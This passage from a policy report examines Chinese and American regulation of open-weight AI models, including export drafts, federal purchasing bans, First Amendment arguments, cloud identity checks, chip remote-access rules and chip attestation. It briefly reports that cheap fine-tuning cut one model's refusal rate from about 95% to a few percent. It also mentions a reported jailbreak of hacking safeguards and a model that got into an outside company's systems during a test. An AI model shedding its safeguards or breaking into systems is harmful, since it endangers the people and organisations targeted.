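Beijing has reasons to move slowly. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones (about 5% as much, according to DeepSeek's founder), and that publishing weights lets developers around the world improve their models. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. Publishing weights gave Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese sources) a way into the American market, where, a company manager said, "people just don't accept your API." Government offices, banks and the military also value the weights because they can run a model offline on sensitive data and no supplier can cut them off.

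A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang two reasons, similar to Webster's, for thinking that publishing a model changes little for national security. Few people can run the biggest models at a threatening scale, and the United States already has stronger ones. Neither reason applies to criminals, who can rent computers and need far less computing power to break into one company than to threaten a state.

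By early July, according to Cheung and Wang, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible restrictions on their strongest models. Officials also suggested that leaking or stealing AI technology could count as a crime under the National Security Law. For commercial reasons, ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing it. Later in July, the state broadcaster CCTV used its Yuyuan Tantian account to explain the case for tiers to the public. As of August, none of these proposals had reached legislation.

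### The October export draft

The first formal proposal, made by China's commerce and science ministries on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The public could comment until 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises Yuyuan Tantian's explanation of the draft.

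The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data rules, and restrict models trained on "important data" whatever their size. A model would count as large if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it had more than two trillion parameters, or its capability ranked in the global top ten.

Some of these thresholds would be easier to apply than others. A regulator can count parameters, but the number is a poor measure of danger, and a developer could stay under the limit with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters. The developer knows how much computation it used in training, but outsiders have to estimate it. Whether a model is in the top ten depends on who does the ranking, and an unchanged model can drop out when others overtake it.

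The exemptions matter more than the thresholds. Offering a restricted model through an API, an app, a web page or "lightweight local deployment" does not count as exporting technology. The rules also do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release would need a licence, but the licence would be automatic. Yuyuan Tantian described the procedure as "immediate reporting and export".

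On 22 October, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The clearance covers the transfer, licensing and overseas deployment of the technology itself. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the clearance. Thirteen days after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and so exceeds the draft's size threshold.

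If the ministries adopt the draft in this form, China will have a registration regime for publishers that rarely refuses anyone. The regime would mainly give the ministry advance notice of which company was about to publish which model. A regulator that has only dealt with public services doesn't get this notice. The ministry could also tighten the regime later by ending the automatic licence for some class of models.

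Neither the tiers nor the export draft restricts running a model inside China. A hospital in Jiangsu that installs a model on its own servers exports nothing, and Cheung and Wang say the top tier would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. The export draft could still limit domestic access indirectly, because anyone abroad can download files from a public Chinese site such as ModelScope. A company refused an export licence could hardly publish the weights there, so ordinary Chinese users would lose access to them too, although they could keep any earlier models they had downloaded.

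### Washington after Kimi K3

The American debate started from a different position because the models that worried officials were foreign and already popular. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described renewed efforts inside the administration to ban such models on cybersecurity grounds. The article also warned that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

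Officials then turned to punishing the developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of obtaining advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). In late July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

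The Entity List would have been an odd tool for restricting the use of a model. It names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence, so it can deprive a developer of chips, but it does not bar Americans from using the developer's products. Zhipu is already on the list, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found the weights of Zhipu's newest model publicly available. The standards agency NIST had identified that model as the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

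Treasury sanctions can go further by forbidding Americans to pay a company or do business with it, but many users of open weights do neither. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House committees found that the holiday rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had used published weights without paying a Chinese developer or having a commercial agreement with one.

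*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) makes the related objection that penalties for the misconduct need not depend on whether a developer publishes its weights. The government itself describes the misconduct as fraudulent access to American APIs and chip smuggling. A company that distilled an American model and kept the result closed would have done the same thing.

Sanctions would have affected hosting more than downloads. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering Kimi K3 on their clouds, in return for up to 30% of the revenue. Analysts quoted by China Money Network thought most companies would struggle to run a model of that size themselves. Keeping K3 off those three clouds would therefore have affected far more potential American users than banning downloads, because few of them had the hardware to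 run a downloaded copy.

Liability is another way to put pressure on hosts. If a cloud company had to pay for damage done with a Chinese model on its servers, it would probably decide that the fees did not justify a risk it could not easily estimate, and drop the model even without a ban. Such a rule would most affect large companies with assets to seize. Small hosts with little money, or hosts abroad, might take on the customers the large companies dropped. No measure adopted in Washington by early December imposed this liability.

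Companies on both sides of the argument had money at stake. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration claimed that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, was part of the campaign against a ban. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that relying on closed systems leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose failure would affect everyone. The letter asked policymakers to tie protections to demonstrated harms and not to assume that closed systems are safer by default.

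Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models. Banning Chinese models would avoid this problem, but Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares the likely result to that of the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. American models could also have done little to fill the gap at the time, since the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

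### What the United States had adopted by December

The government restricted its own purchases first. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, relies on a 2018 law on government supply chain security. It also covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's models, and agencies can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It does not apply to national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

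Broader measures were still bills. The chairman of the House select committee welcomed the order, but Congress would have to pass the No Adversarial AI Act to extend it to all models from "foreign adversary" countries (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two other proposals and finds that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

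| Measure | Whom it would bind | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies, and suppliers whose products use DeepSeek | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Bill, October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and software vendors that sell to them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department, for models linked to ten named Chinese companies | Not law in mid-October |
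| Entity List designation over distillation | Exporters supplying the listed company | Not adopted by mid-October |
| General ban on hosting or private use | Clouds, download sites, companies and individuals | Not adopted |

On 20 November, the House committees were still asking for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and in high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. None of their main recommendations was a general ban (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Congress was also working on a softer measure, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Separately, the administration issued rules in November on remote access to American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect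 access to American AI*, 2026).

Government purchasing rules can change what private companies do, because a company that sells software to the government may find it simpler to drop a banned model everywhere than to keep two versions. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect among defence contractors and regulated industries. Evidence from DoorDash suggests that a company willing to comply would find it tolerable. DoorDash had 25 Chinese model families in substantial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs. It estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost at once.

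Finding out which products contain a Chinese model is harder. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. This would be a form of registration, like China's rule that a service must display the name of its model, but it would depend on suppliers telling the truth.

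To prevent evasion, the Senate's defence bill would also cover "derivative models" whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. CTGT's finance model, trained on DeepSeek's answers, would appear to qualify even though it had not inherited DeepSeek's political censorship. The meaning of "substantially" is open to dispute. Tens of thousands of variants are in circulation, so an honest contractor might not know which models its own was derived from.

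Restricting a model in government offices doesn't protect anyone else from it, and does little to protect a state from attackers who use it. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 to prevent leaks of official data. In September and October 2026, according to public reports cited by the House committees, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The Korean rule was never meant to stop such an attack.

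### The exemption for published weights

American export law already requires licences for sensitive technology, but a large exception could limit its use for controlling model weights. The export regulations do not apply to most technology that counts as "published", meaning that someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Lawfare notes, in a discussion of biological information, that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results would generally not count as published.

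In January 2025, the Commerce Department first applied export controls to model weights, requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the provision that excluded published weights. The department said at the time that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh" the risks, which left it room to change its position.

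Oddly, a company would need a licence under that rule to send an advanced model's weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to give the same weights to everyone in the world. The exemption makes more sense in terms of enforcement, because once the weights are public, requiring a licence for any particular transfer can't stop a foreigner from downloading them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason published models have stayed outside the controls.

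The department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang describe the rule as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press describes it as unenforced. No general licence requirement for weights was operating when Kimi K3 appeared. The department did, however, send Anthropic an order in June 2026 that led the company to switch off two closed models.

Officials could remove the exemption and require a licence before a model is first published. This would let them act before release, the one point at which an order is effective, but only against developers subject to American law. It would not cover Chinese models such as Kimi and GLM, because an American who downloads one is importing it. Just Security adds that licensing would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.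 Export law is designed to stop things from leaving a country, so limits on imports are more relevant to domestic use.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

Like the American exemption, the Chinese draft leaves out material that is already public. The American exemption also frees a model from control when it is first published, without the developer having to notify anyone. The Chinese draft would require the developer to report a listed model before publishing it, and the developer would then receive a licence automatically.

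### Whether weights are speech

An American rule requiring permission to publish would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. That presumption would apply to a model's weights only if publishing them counts as speech.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required a licence to post encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the human-readable form of a program. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and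 the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules, and added that judges should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

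Courts have sometimes given more weight to that second consideration. In 2001, an appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting the program or linking to it on its website, because the order was aimed at the program's function. These cases give a publisher of source code a serious argument, but they don't guarantee that the publisher would win.

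Publishers have a harder First Amendment case for weights than for source code, because programmers read source code but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this ground that weights function mainly as machine-readable instructions. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still regard a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, and they think Congress must authorize one, citing the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

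A publisher could reply that people use software to study weights. Researchers did this when they found a feature linked to Chinese government positions inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A restriction on publishing would stop that kind of research as well as misuse. This argument seems stronger for a scientist who wants to share a small experimental model than for a company distributing a product.

In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ruling gives some support to a ban on hosting Chinese models, which would also apply to intermediaries. But the Court relied on the danger that China could collect data about TikTok's American users. A model running on an American server need not send anything to China, so the government would have to justify a ban with some other danger, such as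 hacking.

No court has decided a case about publishing weights on these grounds. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calling First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. Ball was looking for cases with good facts and for people outside the laboratories with standing to sue, and he wanted to get past the slogan that code is speech. Until somebody brings such a case, requiring a licence to publish is legally riskier than limiting government purchases, which restricts nobody's speech directly. This may partly explain why Washington limited purchases first.

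### Safety tests as a condition of market access

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for a rule that would treat open and closed models alike. The administration's voluntary safety review for advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, which MacCarthy considers illogical. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights does not make the successor safer, so it is a poor reason to skip the review.

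MacCarthy argues that it should be illegal to offer a model in the United States if it fails the tests, whatever its origin. Enforcement would target download sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where most people run them. Determined users could still turn to an underground market, but ordinary companies would avoid it. MacCarthy adds that requiring every developer to pass the tests before entering the American market would give Washington leverage in safety talks with China.

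The usual reply is that only compliant companies would lose access. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who points out that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so legitimate American companies and researchers would obey a ban while bad actors downloaded the files anyway.

MacCarthy's claim about hosts holds up best for the largest models. A hobbyist would need about 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro with 4-bit weights. Airbnb's modified Qwen models run on American service providers' infrastructure and handle about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. A ban on hosting models would directly affect that use, and Airbnb would presumably obey it.

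The claim fails for small models, which need no cloud, and for copies that people downloaded before the ban. It is also weak for models hosted abroad, because an American could send requests to a foreign server running the banned model, and the United States has no national firewall to block the connection. MacCarthy recognises the problem of companies and facilities abroad and relies on international cooperation to solve it.

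Peng is right about existing copies, but "only" is too strong. The Chinese evidence suggests that inconvenience deters most people, including many who are not especially law-abiding, and a criminal who wants the strongest open model still has to find a machine that can run it. But a ban can't keep the model from the people the tests are mainly meant to guard against, such as a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers.

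MacCarthy answers the objection about enforcement by comparing weights with guns, which many countries restrict despite illegal sales. Copyright, another of MacCarthy's examples, is a closer match. A film is as easy to copy as a model, and the law works mainly by making platforms take copies down, while private copies survive. That has protected a good deal of commerce, but it would not be enough if a single private copy could cause a disaster.

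A user can also remove the safeguards a model had when it passed the test. The House committees reported that an estimated $4,400 of work had cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak because users usually fine-tune a closed model on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for abuse and close the account. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

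Altered versions of models would also be hard to regulate. Users have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. A regulator could not test each one, so it would have to apply the parent model's test result to its derivatives. This could work if the parent's test had assumed that users would alter the model in the most harmful way. A download site would also struggle to block altered versions of a banned model. It can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but quantising or fine-tuning the model produces different files, which somebody can upload under a new name.

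The threat of exclusion gives less leverage over a Chinese developer that gives its weights away than over one that sells access, because it has less to lose. But Moonshot wanted a share of American cloud revenue, and its licence calls for a separate agreement with large inference businesses. A rule that kept Kimi off the main American clouds would therefore cost Moonshot money, even if Americans could still legally download the weights. No government has yet tried this on a developer of open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the loss would be large enough to make Moonshot submit to American tests.

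## Identity checks on cloud computing and controls on chips

A government that cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still have power over the computers that run it, because cloud companies and sellers of data-centre chips are few and easy for officials to find. How useful this power is depends mainly on how much memory the model needs, because people can run a small enough model on their own computers, where no company can check who is using it.

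### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the model's weights in fast memory. A model with 30 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes (30 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The same calculation for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, gives 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least ten of them.

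The real files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per weight. The 4-bit format that Moonshot used also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The model therefore needs twelve H200 chips, which in practice means two servers, since servers usually hold eight.

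A model also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation so far. If the 30-billion-weight model has 48 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, a fairly typical design, it needs about 0.2 megabytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens then takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on the card beside the weights, but one of 128,000 tokens needs 25 gigabytes and doesn't. A company that serves many people at once needs this memory for each of them. Moonshot AI eased the problem in Kimi K3, where 69 of the 93 layers use a method designed to keep this memory from growing with the conversation.

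The table applies the formula to the model sizes in Raschka's survey and to Kimi K3.

| Weights | Size at 4 bits | Least hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| 105 billion | 53 GB | Three consumer cards, or an expensive laptop |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | Two H200 chips |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Four H200 chips |
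| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB (1.56 TB as released) | Twelve H200 chips |

One way users can push these limits is to store the weights with even fewer bits, which lowers quality further. Volunteers published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a version that by the same formula takes up about 875 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H200 chips. GrEarl's *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers a 2-bit version for llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models at home. It should need around 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

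The other way is to leave the weights on a disk and accept a very slow model. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, but it uses different weights from one token to the next. A fast solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so a reply might run to 5,000 tokens and take seven hours. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten the wait, but few people would tolerate what remained.

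### What the hardware costs

Few large customers publish what they pay for data-centre chips, but one deal gives a rough idea. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Chinese company Tencent secured 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors through the Japanese provider Datasection for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 each. If the contracts run for three years, that is about $3 per processor per hour.

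Hugging Face's site for Dell customers lists one machine compatible with Moonshot's Kimi K3, a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. Together the chips have more than two terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. At $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost $24 an hour to rent, or about $17,500 for a month of constant use. In 2025, such a server sold for something like half a million dollars, while a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory sold for roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

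The monthly price would put off a hobbyist, but an afternoon with Kimi K3 costs about $100 at the hourly rate. Someone who wants to use a very strong model briefly, for legitimate or harmful purposes, needs a cloud account but not much money. An identity check on cloud customers could therefore affect people whom the price would not stop.

The same divide between home computers and the cloud appeared when Kimi K3 came out. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* warned Mac owners that most of them could not run the model. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, offered it only through the cloud. Moonshot recommended serving it from a "supernode", a large group of closely linked chips.

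### Which models a data-centre rule can reach

In late 2026, a single graphics card can run models of around 30 billion weights, and an enthusiast's several cards can run models a little above 100 billion. Nearly everyone needs data-centre chips to run models with several hundred billion weights or more, so a rule for cloud companies and chip sellers can affect almost all use of these models.

Small models improve, so an ability that needs a data centre today will later run on a home computer. If home computers stay within a year of the frontier, as Epoch AI estimated, and the best open models stay three to seven months behind it, a data-centre rule would control a new ability for five to nine months at most. The rule would have to keep restricting new models to have a lasting effect.

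The estimate comes from benchmarks, and small models may lag further on long, complicated tasks. A home computer can run a model reasonably well for one person, but a criminal who wants hundreds of copies attacking different companies at once will probably have to rent chips, even if each copy is small.

Many governments could not make such a rule. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites research from 2024 that found public cloud regions, meaning clusters of data centres open to paying customers, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had graphics chips. Elsewhere, people who need such chips rent them abroad, from companies that their own government does not regulate.

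### How a cloud identity check would work

A know-your-customer (KYC) check on cloud computing would copy what banks do. The provider would collect a customer's name, address and payment details, and for a company the names of its owners. It would verify them against documents or a database and turn away anyone it couldn't identify. It would keep the records in case investigators asked for them, and report certain activities to the state. Resellers, which rent chips from a large provider and rent them out to others, would have to do the same, because the provider may know nothing about their customers.

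Choosing what triggers a report is the hard part. Training a leading model is easy to recognise because it uses thousands of linked chips for weeks. Running a finished model may take eight or sixteen chips and is hard to distinguish from many other kinds of work. A drug company simulating molecules or a bank training a fraud detector might rent the same server for the same number of hours.

Suppose a regulator required a report on every customer who rents eight or more data-centre chips. If 10,000 customers rented that many in a month and 50 of them were using a restricted model, one report in 200 would identify a customer officials were looking for. A customer running a 30-billion-weight model on a single chip would not be reported.

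A company that runs a model for its customers knows which model they are using, but one that rents out bare servers knows only how many chips a customer has, for how long, and how much data passes in and out. A 1.5-terabyte download from Hugging Face would be a strong hint, but the connection is encrypted, so the provider could not tell Kimi K3 from a large dataset without looking inside the customer's machine.

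Identity checks are also of little use without a rule on who may use a model. Chinese cloud companies already verify their customers under the country's real-name rules. But the Interim Measures exempt internal use, so a hospital that rents a server to run GLM for its own doctors commits no filing violation for the cloud company to report. To restrict private use through the cloud, a state would need both to check customers' identities and to require them to have permission to use the model.

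### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, verify the customer's identity. They would have recorded names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

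The proposal was not meant to control who used a finished model. A foreign customer who rented a server to run a downloaded model would have had to show identification, but the provider would not have had to report anything about the model. An American would only have had to establish that they were American to train or run a model. The rule would have produced a list of foreign customers and a smaller list of their large training runs.

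The rule never took effect. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* notes that the reporting requirements did not get past the proposal stage and that the government later revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, on which they were based. The identity checks were also based on an order from January 2021, but the department did not put them into force either.

### Remote access to chips abroad

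Later American measures have dealt with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could still use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Tencent's deal with Datasection relied on this gap. INF Tech, another Chinese company, also used it when it rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Introl.

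The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by treating some kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports, so that the government could require a licence for them. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, argued that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", ABC News reported. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November.

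Three days after the vote, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, the bureau would consider applications to sell H200-class chips to buyers in China if, among other conditions, the buyer had KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. It would be relying on Chinese companies to check who used their servers, and those checks would be hard to verify from Washington.

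The broadest measure so far, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department issued the rule under a 2018 export law without first asking for comments. The public has until 19 January to respond.

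A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

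Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a data centre needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips are sold, even if it had no part in the original export. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think the risk of diversion is higher than normal. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

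The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates about 15,800, so Chinese companies could use roughly 760 of them in one overseas data centre without the operator needing a licence on their account. That is enough to run about 60 copies of Kimi K3 at twelve chips each. The bureau wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but a limit this high affects training much more.

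Customers could also spread their work over several data centres. The bureau anticipated this by adding together "linked" centres, which share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. A customer that rented from several unconnected companies, each below the limit, would be much harder to detect.

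| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Foreign customers of American cloud companies, with reports on large training runs | Never took effect |
| January 2026 rule on H200-class chips | Buyers in China, which must check their own remote users | Adopted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled technology over the internet | Passed by the House, not known to have become law |
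| November 2026 rule | Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries, and chip exports to five more countries | In force |

None of the four applies to an American who rents chips from an American company to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, since export law concerns what leaves the country. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for approved data centres abroad that let customers rent computers there for inference without restriction, unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing at home. The government has since withdrawn the wider rule that contained those conditions.

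Enforcement has been slow even against known companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. According to a government statement quoted by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. If investigating one large intermediary takes two years, officials are unlikely to find thousands of small customers this way.

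### The order to bar foreigners from two models

The clearest test of identity checks on AI users involved closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Khawam, the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

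Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days of negotiation and changes to the licence, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners. The legal basis was disputed because the government had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it.

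The developer of a hosted model typically has a user's email address, payment card details and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. A French engineer may live in Texas and pay with an American card. A business customer that builds a product on the model may also have thousands of users whose names the developer has never seen. Cloud providers and their resellers would face the same problems.

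Anthropic had only hours, however, and such a check may be possible with a year's notice. Banks verify millions of customers when they open accounts, and Chinese platforms can rely on phone numbers already registered to a person. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 the same month also suggests that screening a small number of customers is manageable. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of screened institutions, then opened it to everyone about thirteen days later.

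A KYC scheme would therefore work best for customers who rent large amounts of computing, because they are relatively few, they sign contracts, and a delay of a few days matters less to them. It would be least effective for people who want one chip for an hour, even though one chip can run most of the models that fit on home computers.

The order also encouraged interest in models that no company can switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business anywhere could download and run. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard both releases as responses to the order. This is doubtful for the models themselves, which take much longer than a day or two to prepare, but more believable for Z.ai's advertising. The order worked at once because nobody had published the weights of the two models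 it covered.

### Checks built into chips

Identity checks establish who is renting a computer but not what the computer is running. Some researchers want the chip itself to provide that information, through a technique called attestation. For an open-weight model, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip that the owner cannot read or change.
2. When a program loads, the chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software and the model's weights.
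3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key and sends it to a verifier, such as a cloud company or a regulator.
4. The verifier checks the signature, which establishes that the message came from a genuine chip, and looks up the fingerprint on a list of registered models.
5. If the model is on the list, the verifier lets the chip run at full speed.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues for controls of this kind as an alternative to restricting publication. Anyone could download a model, but a chip would limit the computing power available for work it could not attest. The chip could also log training runs, which might reveal that someone was removing a model's safeguards. A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to enforce agreed rules on what the chip may do.

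Other designs would establish where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted server within two milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server, because the signal travels there and back. This would help to find smuggled chips but would not help a state to restrict domestic use, since the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

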